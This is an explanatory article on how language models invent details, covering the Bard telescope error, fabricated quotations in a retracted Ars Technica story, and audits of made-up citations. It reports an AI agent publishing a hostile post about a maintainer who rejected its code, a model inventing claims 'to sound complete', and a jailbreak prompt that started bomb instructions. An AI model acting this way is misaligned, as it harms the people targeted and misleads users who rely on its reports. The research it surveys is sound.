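# Invented details in otherwise accurate AI answers

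## What an invented detail is and how a model comes to write one

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting what is likely to come next, piece by piece. A common fault in their answers is the invented detail, which is a specific date, name, number, quotation or reference that the model produced without support, inside a largely correct answer. Researchers usually treat such errors as a kind of hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The term also covers answers that are entirely false.

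A well-known case dates from February 2023, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2023), announced Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. The announcement included a sample exchange in which a user asked for new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard gave three. The Space.com article *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion* reports that two were correct, those on "green pea" galaxies and on galaxies 13 billion years old. The third, which was wrong, was that the telescope "took the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google's Bard unveil contains a mistake, furthering negative investor sentiment*.

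The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture, of the planet 2M1207 b, in 2004, according to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010). Webb did not reach space until the end of 2021. It took a specialist to notice the error. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay posted a correction on Twitter on 7 February, which Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong* reprinted. When the press reported the error, Google's parent company Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value in a day, though RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* attributes the fall to a disappointing company event as well as the error.

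Bard's sentence was very close to a true one. In September 2022, NASA (2022) published Webb's first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system) and noted that the Hubble telescope had taken such images before. A newspaper report from the same day, *Nasa reveals first ever image of planet outside our solar system* (Kelvey, 2022), had a headline ending "taken by Webb telescope", which could mean either the first image of any exoplanet or Webb's first. No evidence ties Bard's error to that headline. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that without the words "very first", the answer would have been that Webb has taken pictures of exoplanets, which is accurate and still informative.

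### Neighbouring kinds of error

"First" counts as a number in the definition above because it gives a position in a series. A detail has "support" if something in the model's training text, or in the material that came with the question, backs it up. Support is different from truth. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked after the Paris games about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo. That answer is out of date, but the training text supports it, so the model did not invent it. An invented detail can also happen to be true, since a date that a model picks at random will sometimes be right. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training text, so they compare its answers with an encyclopedia or the web, and the usual sign of invention is a detail that is false and oddly specific.

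A wholly false answer differs from an accurate one with an invented detail. Bang and colleagues asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and in their example a model describes its unique collection of novels. Other answers are wrong on the point in question but right about the rest. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (it was Jon Fosse) and then describes Murakami's novels correctly. By their definition, an answer is a hallucination if any of its claims is false. A claim is a short statement of one piece of information that a checker can judge on its own. Bard's answer and the Storyhouse answer therefore both count as hallucinations.

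An invented detail may well be more troublesome for a reader when the rest of the answer is correct. Suppose an answer makes twenty claims and one is invented. A reader who checks three at random has a 15% chance of finding the invented one, and is more likely to come away reassured.

Misreading a document is another error that resembles inventing a detail but differs from it. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a made-up news article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations. The summary reports the revenue correctly but says the company beat expectations. This contradicts information the model was given, so anyone with the article can find the mistake. If the summary had added a date that the article never gave, that date would have been an invented detail, even though the model had a document to work from.

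An invented detail is not normally a lie either. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses the common definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false and intends the listener to accept. A model that has stored no birth date for a person but writes one anyway has no belief about the date that its statement could contradict.

### Writing one piece at a time

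An LLM can write a date it has not stored partly because of how it generates text. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts it, models are therefore "always supposed to give a guess for the next word".

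Many pages in the training text follow the words "Albert Einstein was born on" with 14 March 1879, so a trained model puts nearly all the probability on that date. An obscure botanist's name might occur only twice in that text, never with a birthday. But the model has learned from millions of other biographies that a date almost always follows "She was born on", so it again gives dates nearly all the probability, this time spread thinly over hundreds of them. The software picks one. The finished sentence has the same form as the one about Einstein, and nothing in it shows whether the date had a probability of 99% or of less than 1%.

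Repeating a question can expose an invented detail. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

A model commits to giving a date a word or two before the date itself. After "She was born", the sentence could still continue with "in Norway" or "into a family of teachers", but after "on", little except a date fits. Models can plan ahead. Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme word before it starts the line that will end in it. A model could therefore, in principle, avoid "on" when it has no date to put there. But the same researchers also found a tendency to finish a sentence already under way. In one test, a trick prompt led the model to begin bomb-making instructions, and it refused only after completing a grammatical sentence. The researchers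 traced this to internal features that promote grammar and consistency. A natural guess is that the same tendency leads models to complete a half-written birth date.

### What each stage of training contributes

The probabilities come from training, and the first stage of training is pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever its output is wrong. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and it picks up grammar, style and most of its facts in this stage. OpenAI stresses that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and that a model should be expected to get facts wrong when they follow no pattern and rarely appear, as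 with birthdays.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but is not yet trained to answer questions. Developers then shape its behaviour in later stages, called post-training. They first train it to imitate example answers. The model learns from the form of these examples as well as their content. If every biography it trains on opens with a full date of birth, it gets practice in opening biographies that way.

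In the next stage of training, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use a variant, mainly for mathematics and code, that rewards results a program can verify instead of relying on people's preferences. A birth date can also be verified, but only by looking it up. A rater who doesn't look it up sees only that one biography has a date and another doesn't.

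None of these stages has to encourage invention. Example answers can say that a date is unknown, and raters can check facts and give lower scores to answers that get them wrong. The stages' actual effect has to be tested by experiment.

Hallucinations have become less common since Bard. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists them among the failures that have declined, though the report itself adds that current systems still sometimes give false information. In 2025, OpenAI published error rates for its GPT-5 models on real ChatGPT traffic, with web search available. For the older GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were incorrect and 20.6% of responses had at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. Web search helps because it gives the model a document to draw on, but it evidently does not eliminate the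 problem.

### Four ways to handle a doubtful detail

Here is the opening of a biography of an imaginary person:

> Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist who catalogued the mosses of the Lofoten islands. She was born on 3 May 1884.

Suppose the writer is certain of the first sentence and fairly sure of the year, but has only a faint idea of the day. The writer can guess the day and keep the second sentence as it is, omit that sentence, or replace it with "She was born in 1884". This last option is a coarser answer, meaning a less precise statement that the precise one implies.

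The coarser answer is at least as likely to be true as the precise one, because it is true whenever the precise one is. If the writer gives the year a 90% chance of being right, and the day a 20% chance provided the year is right, then the full date has a chance of 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. "In 1884" has a 90% chance, and "in the 1880s" would have more. The reader loses the day, which matters to someone filling in a family tree and to hardly anyone else. The method stops being useful when the answer becomes too coarse, since "born in the nineteenth century" is safe but tells the reader almost nothing.

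Omission is safer still, but the more a model leaves out, the more correct information it may lose. Abstention, which means declining to answer at all, would throw away the mosses along with the birthday. Withholding answers can also lose a lot of correct information when each question asks for a single fact. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds those in which it has the least confidence. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. It lost so many because its confidence signal had weak discrimination, meaning that it was poor at separating individual right answers from wrong ones. Many right answers had the same confidence scores as wrong ones, and the simulation used about as much overlap as studies of real models report.

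Yona and colleagues prefer a fourth option, hedging: "She was probably born on 3 May 1884." They propose to reserve the word hallucination for confident errors, so a wrong date with an honest "probably" would no longer count. They add that the hedge has to vary with the case. A model that attached 60% confidence to every answer, and was right 60% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often answers given at that confidence are right. But it would not help the reader decide which dates to trust.

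A hedged answer, unlike a coarser one, still contains the doubtful date, which someone may copy without the "probably". It is also harder to score. Liu and colleagues warn checkers against treating "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true", and "probably born on 3 May" is difficult to mark wrong whatever the records show. The coarser answer, "born in 1884", is a plain statement that a checker can look up.

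Goren and colleagues have built a method on the third option, which replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones. Whether models can learn to do this without becoming uselessly vague is still an open question. Three other open questions come first: where the invented details come from in a given case, whether the usual ways of scoring an answer detect them at all, and whether training rewards a model for writing the full date when it had only the year.

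## The quotations Ars Technica retracted in February 2026

On 13 February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about a dispute between a software engineer and an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The dispute was real, but the engineer, Scott Shambaugh, had never said or written the words the article attributed to him. The reporter has described how the quotations got into his draft, so they can be traced most of the way from a chatbot to publication.

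### From a blog post to a false quotation

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent, submitted a change to the code, and he rejected it. The account then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh responded with his own post, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to and quoted on 12 February.

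Ars Technica published its article the next day at 2:40 pm Eastern time. The site took it down at 4:22 pm, according to the retraction notice reprinted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). The last part of the text survives in a repost, Creative Collaboration's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (2026). It contains six sentences in quotation marks, spread over three passages and presented as Shambaugh's writing.

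In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the quotations "nice quotes" and said that he had never written them and that Ars Technica had not contacted him. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reports that Ars Technica readers noticed too. A reporter for 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* searched the blog for one of the passages, about "the boundary between human intent and machine output", but did not find it.

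Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the article's two authors, explained what happened in a 15 February statement that Aftermath reprinted. He said he was in bed with Covid and a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to a draft from the day before. He tried to extract word-for-word passages for his outline with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He mistook the paraphrase for the original and did not compare it with the post.

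Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause. His blog blocks AI programs, so he supposed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it could not open the page. In Edwards's account, however, the model had the whole post. Edwards was there, and Shambaugh's later experience also supports him, because chatbots often broke off when Shambaugh asked them to research the affair, much as the first tool had refused.

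Edwards did not say in his statement what he had asked ChatGPT to do, or whether he or ChatGPT added the quotation marks. If ChatGPT returned an ordinary summary and Edwards mistook its sentences for extracts, the false detail arose when a person put them in quotation marks. The site's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, attributed the error to the software. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published on 15 February, he wrote of "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

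### What the retraction took with it

The rest of the article seems to have been largely sound. The rejected code and the hostile blog post both existed, Shambaugh complained only about the quotations, and Edwards says that he and his co-author, Kyle Orland, wrote the text themselves. 404 Media separately questioned whether MJ Rathbun had acted on its own or a person had been directing it or posing as it, but that doubt applied to every outlet's coverage of the affair.

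Ars Technica nevertheless withdrew the entire article instead of correcting it. The notice gave no reason beyond the site's "standards", and some readers concluded that the underlying story was false. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state what had been wrong with it. A scoring system that weights every claim equally, as the biography-checking method FActScore does, would have recorded a few errors in a mostly accurate text, although six faulty sentences were enough to discredit the rest for some readers.

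Fisher apologised to Shambaugh and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month, Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars Technica has since published its AI policy, last updated on 22 April 2026. It forbids reporters to use AI tools to generate, extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. This rules out the tool Edwards tried first, which was meant to copy passages exactly.

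### Exact words

Quotation marks mean that a person used those exact words, so even a fair summary of someone's opinion becomes false when a writer puts it in quotation marks. In the post that Willison quoted, Shambaugh called himself the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", then jokingly translated the jargon, saying an AI had tried to "bully its way into your software". Ars Technica quoted him as saying "Open source maintainers function as supply chain gatekeepers for widely used software". That is a reasonable summary of his view, but the wording isn't his.

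An invented quotation is harder to catch than an invented birth date because a model can build it from what the speaker is known to believe. One false passage had Shambaugh warning that agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives" and publish them at scale. In the post disowning it, he worried about agents "gathering information, adding in fake details" and posting the results online. Someone who knew his views well would have found nothing odd in the false passage, so only Shambaugh or a reader who checked it against his post could have caught it.

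A writer who knows the gist of a statement but not the wording can be less specific and use indirect speech, as in "Shambaugh warned that agents could publish personal attacks at scale". The reader loses only the speaker's exact words.

False quotations come in two main kinds. An altered quotation is a real one that has been reworded, cut or rearranged, while a fabricated quotation has no original. Journalists found both in a single answer during a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They had asked Perplexity, an AI search assistant, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000. This quotation was altered from the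 BBC article that Perplexity cited, in which Graham said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of that size. The answer also included a quotation from a city council spokesperson that was apparently fabricated, as the BBC could not find the words anywhere.

Graham's meaning survived the rewording, but altered quotations do not always keep their meaning. In another answer, Perplexity ended a quotation about Turkey by saying that EU membership criteria "remain unmet". The European Parliament had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation", which describes the EU's position, not Turkey's progress. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and the evaluator suspected that the error came from news reports that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT also attributed a genuine quotation to the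 wrong person, crediting President Zelensky with a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair".

The line between altered and invented quotations is blurred, since a loose enough paraphrase has no identifiable original. Shambaugh's "gatekeepers" line looks like an alteration, while nobody has pointed to a source for the sentence about human intent and machine output. People caught with false quotations may prefer to call them paraphrases. In March 2026, the freelance journalist Menno van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC. Vandermeersch said he had worked from AI summaries of reports and should have presented the words as paraphrase. One of the people he misquoted replied in *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*,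 2026) that there had been nothing to paraphrase. The writer had searched for the supposed remark, about "immersive knowledge", and found no trace of it.

### How often assistants misquote

The Ars Technica case shows how a false quotation can get into print, but not how often chatbots produce them. The EBU and BBC study is the best large measurement available, though it covers a particular kind of use. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion and context, using a scale of no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant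 issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, and 20% had significant issues with accuracy.

The journalists judged direct quotations separately, checking whether the words matched the cited source and belonged to the person named. Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had significant issues with it. The rate was 20% for Gemini, 4% for Copilot, and roughly 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity together. Copilot also quoted least often, in 190 of its 675 answers, compared with 290 of 675 for Gemini. Copilot may have been more selective about when to quote, but quoting less does not by itself lower the rate, which covers only answers with quotations.

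The 12% combines fabricated, altered and misattributed quotations, so it doesn't measure invention alone. It counts answers, so an answer with three bad quotations counts once. It also comes from assistants that could search the web and were answering questions about the news. A model working from memory, or summarising a pasted document as Edwards apparently asked one to do, might do better or worse.

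The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, and its journalists' results allow a rough comparison. They found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers in the first round and 37% of 237 in the second. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of that size. Gemini accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed none. The two rounds also tested slightly different products, because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first and free versions in the second.

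Assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the international study, or 0.5%, counting questions that broadcasters added themselves. In the first BBC round, the figure was 3%. Some questions were easy, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and assistants had no reason to refuse those. But one BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have admitted that the facts were not known.

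These figures describe products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. No later round seems to have followed, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results in July. A more recent test did not measure quotations but points to some progress against propaganda. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines at not repeating them.

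Quotations are easy to check by machine, since a program can search the source for the exact words. *TenetBench* (2026), a collection of Russian texts for testing models against professional codes of ethics, used an AI judge to read other models' answers and quote a fragment as evidence whenever it found a breach of a prohibition. A word-for-word search found only 62% of the 1,343 quoted fragments. Another 288 differed from the original only in formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85, about 6%, did not occur in the answer at all. The judge had the text available throughout, as ChatGPT did in Edwards's account. An exact search alone would not have separated the altered and apparently fabricated quotations from those with harmless formatting differences.

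A quotation can also be exact without supporting the claim beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support clinical claims with verbatim quotations. A second model then judged the claims that had at least one quotation confirmed as word-for-word. By a strict standard, the quotations supported 79% of gpt-5-mini's claims but 62% of those from the newer gpt-5.4-mini. By a lenient standard, both models scored above 99%. Longer claims did worse on the strict test, with gpt-5.4-mini's rate falling from 77% for claims under 25 words to about 52% for claims of 35 words or more.

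## Citations and form fields that must be filled

A reference, like a form, has fixed parts to fill in: authors, a title, a journal and a year. A model that has learned only some of them has to leave a gap or make something up. Asking for references might therefore cause the invention, and the same model might invent nothing if it could explain the topic in its own words. Two studies from 2026 tested this idea, one with citations and the other with forms.

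### An audit of 69,557 citations

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026), Naser asked ten models from six developers, without web search, for papers on 101 topics in four fields. The instructions asked for at least eight papers per answer, with full details, and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. Half of the prompts asked for the most influential papers on a topic and half for recent advances. Naser ran each prompt three times.

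A program extracted 69,557 citations and looked each one up in three scholarly databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It scored the closest match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted a citation as confirmed if it scored 80 or more and as hallucinated if it scored less. By that standard, 42% were hallucinated. A cutoff of 65 lowers the figure to 17%.

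| Model | Unconfirmed (below 80) | Unconfirmed (below 65) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

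The lenient column is probably closer to what most people mean by a made-up reference. A model with web search checked 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79 and classified 71 as real. Only 6% of the citations that Naser called hallucinated bore no resemblance to any known publication.

Rates also varied by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the gap to how much of each field's work models were trained on, since AI research circulates freely online in preprints and blog posts, while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals.

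The overall rates seem to combine papers the models recalled with papers they picked from a list. In a further set of prompts, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to pick five, which requires no recall. Including these picks would explain why the rates for recalled papers, 55.0% for influential papers and 74.1% for recent ones, were so much higher than 42%. GPT-5-mini's first place is doubtful for the same reason. If it picked five papers from every list, those picks made up about 3,000 of its 3,555 citations.

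Naser also had the models explain the same topics in prose, to find out whether they cite without being asked. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that citation hallucination seems to be "an induced, not intrinsic, phenomenon". But the appendix shows that Naser had instructed the models not to cite papers, authors or references in these answers. The experiment therefore compared a prompt that required eight papers with one that prohibited them, and it mostly shows that models follow instructions. It doesn't show what they do when a prompt doesn't mention references.

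### The same question with and without a form

A cleaner test changes only the format of the answer. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) did this with thirteen models in July 2026. In one set of trials, the model saw a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. It answered in one of three formats. The first was a few sentences of free text. The second was a form in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data in named fields, and every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank. The third was a JSON form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, some themes and a representative quotation.

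When answering in free text, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. When it had to fill in the required form, it invented one in all 40. It reported, for instance, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. When it had an "insufficient evidence" option, it invented nothing.

| Model | Free text | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Required form |
|---|---|---|---|
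| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

No other model showed such a clear switch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were already inventing reactions in most of their free-text answers, so the form can't be the main cause for them. The "insufficient evidence" option also did little for them. When Usman also ran five open-weight models with software that forced every answer to fit the form, they never used the option for the sentiment, themes or quotation, though they sometimes used it for a less important field on how controversial the post was.

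Haiku scored 0% on the required form because it wrote a prose explanation instead of filling it in all 40 times. Opus did much the same in 39 of 53 trials. When a form has no honest option, a model must either invent an answer or break the format, and software that requires a completed form will treat a broken format as a crash. Usman's 100% figures therefore measure which instruction a model prioritizes as much as how it judges the replies.

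A second set of trials, with customer support tickets, shows which fields of a form a model is more likely to fill with invented details. One ticket was marked high priority and recorded three earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it had only "call audio not transcribed". The form required the customer's sentiment from a fixed list, the main complaints and a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 filled in a sentiment, such as "frustrated", in all 20 trials and invented complaints in three. It never invented a quotation of the kind that Ars Technica had to retract, and wrote "no quote available" in that field instead.

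The quotation field accepts any text, so a disclaimer fits there, but a fixed list doesn't allow one. "Frustrated" is a reasonable guess about someone who has had to get in touch several times. But a manager who sees it in a summary of a hundred calls will take it as a record of what the customer said. Adding "insufficient evidence" to the list fixed the problem for GPT-5.5. None of the Claude models invented anything on the tickets in any format, not even Sonnet, which had made up a crowd's reaction in 90% of its required forms.

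A request for a set number of references has a similar effect to a required field. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references to go with each of 1,000 papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high, without web search. They could verify 78.3% of the references at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. At both settings the model almost always gave the number requested, and 1,999 of the 2,000 lists had all 20 references.

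Some models decline to supply a reference. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses, which stated that it could not give reliable details, but most of the 26 models never declined. Of the references Opus did give, 21.3% were to papers the researchers could not find.

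### Details nobody asked for

Neither experiment shows that models invent details only when asked for them. Naser's program searched the prose explanations for formal citations and counted one only if it had at least two of the usual marks, such as an author with a year, a journal name, or a volume and page number. The program would have missed an invented date or statistic in the same explanations.

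Models do add such details unasked. Bard's user asked about new discoveries, and the question didn't call for a claim about which telescope was first. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September working session with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model reported tables of results accurately but also made three unsupported statements about the study's design, including a wrong description of what one program file did. It used the same confident tone throughout. When the user challenged it, the model replied that it had made the statements up "to sound complete". That is weak evidence of the cause, because the model may have invented this explanation too, and the user's questions may have called for some of the statements.

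Naser's conclusion therefore seems too strong. More likely, models invent details where the text needs a specific kind of information, and a request is one of several things that can create that need. A required field or a demand for eight papers can create it, but so can the model's own wording, as when it starts a sentence with "She was born on" in a biography that wasn't required to include a birthday. A form's designer can add an "unknown" option, but a user can't easily foresee which details a model will add without being asked.

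### Why a reference can be half right

Most of the citations that failed Naser's check were recognisable versions of real papers. To study how this happens, Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 recommend five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Although the prompt allowed the model to leave a field blank if unsure, only 15 references were entirely correct. Another 17 matched no known paper, and the other 68 were real papers with some details wrong.

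Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the training text. The more citations a paper had, the more accurately GPT-4.1 reproduced its details. Accuracy on titles and first authors improved steadily from fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. This is probably because people who discuss a paper online mention its title and first author, while page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. A model can therefore have a paper's title stored reliably but almost nothing about its page numbers.

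One of the 68 was a paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks", which had over 12,000 citations. GPT-4.1 got the title, the first author and most of the co-authors right, but it named the wrong journal, gave the year as 2023 instead of 2020, and gave the pages as 945–963 instead of 9459–9474.

The title can also be wrong. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar names. GPT-4.1 listed the real authors and journal but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which matches neither paper. Niimi suggests that the model blended several similar, well-known papers. The 2020 paper had 19,612 citations, so being widely cited evidently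 doesn't prevent this error.

Oddly, heavily cited papers were no more likely than others to have the right year. Niimi concludes that the model guesses the year from when a topic was most active. But the prompt may have contributed, because it asked for recent papers and its template used 2023 as the sample year. GPT-4.1 gave 2023 in all four of the faulty references that Niimi shows alongside the real ones.

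Topaz and colleagues examined references in which the model had named a real paper and supplied an identifying number that led to it. The year was right in 95.8% of these and the journal in 97.1%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%, usually because the model had given the correct first author and invented the others. The models had presumably learned these papers well, since they also gave the right number. Co-authors were a weak point in both studies.

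### Agreement between models

A model that has to make up part of a reference is unlikely to make up the same thing twice, and another model is unlikely to make it up at all. But a real, much-cited title is in the training text of every large model. Using the databases, Naser confirmed 16.5% of the titles given by only one of the ten models, 87.4% of those given by two, and 95.6% of those given by three or more.

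Asking one model the same question repeatedly also helps identify invented citations. Among citations that a model gave in only one of three runs, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or more. OpenAI's researchers saw the same effect when a chatbot gave them three different titles for one dissertation.

Requiring models to agree selects references that are likely to be real, but it doesn't make any model more accurate. It also discards real references that only one model knew, which will tend to be obscure. The 95.6% may overstate how well the method works. If Naser's calculation included the papers that models picked from supplied lists, some of the agreement came from the lists and not from memory.

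Fake references also look slightly different from real ones. In Naser's data, the unconfirmed citations listed 1.81 authors on average, against 2.07 for the confirmed ones, and only 5% used "et al.", against 22%. They also had somewhat more recent dates. None of these signs is much use alone, but a classifier combined 27 features of the text without looking anything up. Given a random pair of one confirmed and one unconfirmed citation, it identified the unconfirmed one about 88% of the time, and about 83% of the time when the citations came from models not represented in its training data. That is accurate enough to decide which references to check first.

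### How many reach published papers

In July 2026, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the commentary's two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, which identify papers in a medical index, into formatted references, and had not checked the results. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. This was another case of filling in a form, since Copilot was given an ID number for each reference and had to fill in every other field.

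The largest attempt to count such references is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of medical and biological journals. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to set aside news articles and other non-academic sources, and tried Google Scholar for whatever was left.

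A title that no search can find may be real but contain a typing error or come from a journal that the databases don't cover. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so Zhao and colleagues took that month's failure rate as a baseline, adjusted for differences between journals, and attributed any later rise to language models. They estimated the number of invented references in a month by multiplying the rise by that month's total number of references. For arXiv in August 2025, the rise was 0.39 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 3,353 invented references.

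Across the four collections, the estimate for 2025 is 146,932. The data stopped in August, so the last four months are projected from a fitted growth curve. Zhao and colleagues call the total conservative because they matched references loosely and only by title, so a real title with invented co-authors counts as genuine. The subtraction would be wrong if something else had made references harder to match since 2022. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports a check in which eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged non-existent agreed with the estimates.

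An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz's group found only 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026, according to a 2026 announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in the same archive for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit identified individual fabricated references, which requires stronger evidence for each one, whereas the subtraction method gives only a total. The students' check supports the larger figure. Both studies found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

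Few of the affected papers are entirely fake. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be matched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half could not be matched rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think that authors ask a model for references, get a list that is mostly real, and copy some of it without checking every entry. Reviewers seldom catch the invented references. When bioRxiv preprints containing them were later published in journals, an estimated 85% of those references remained.

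## FActScore: biographies checked claim by claim

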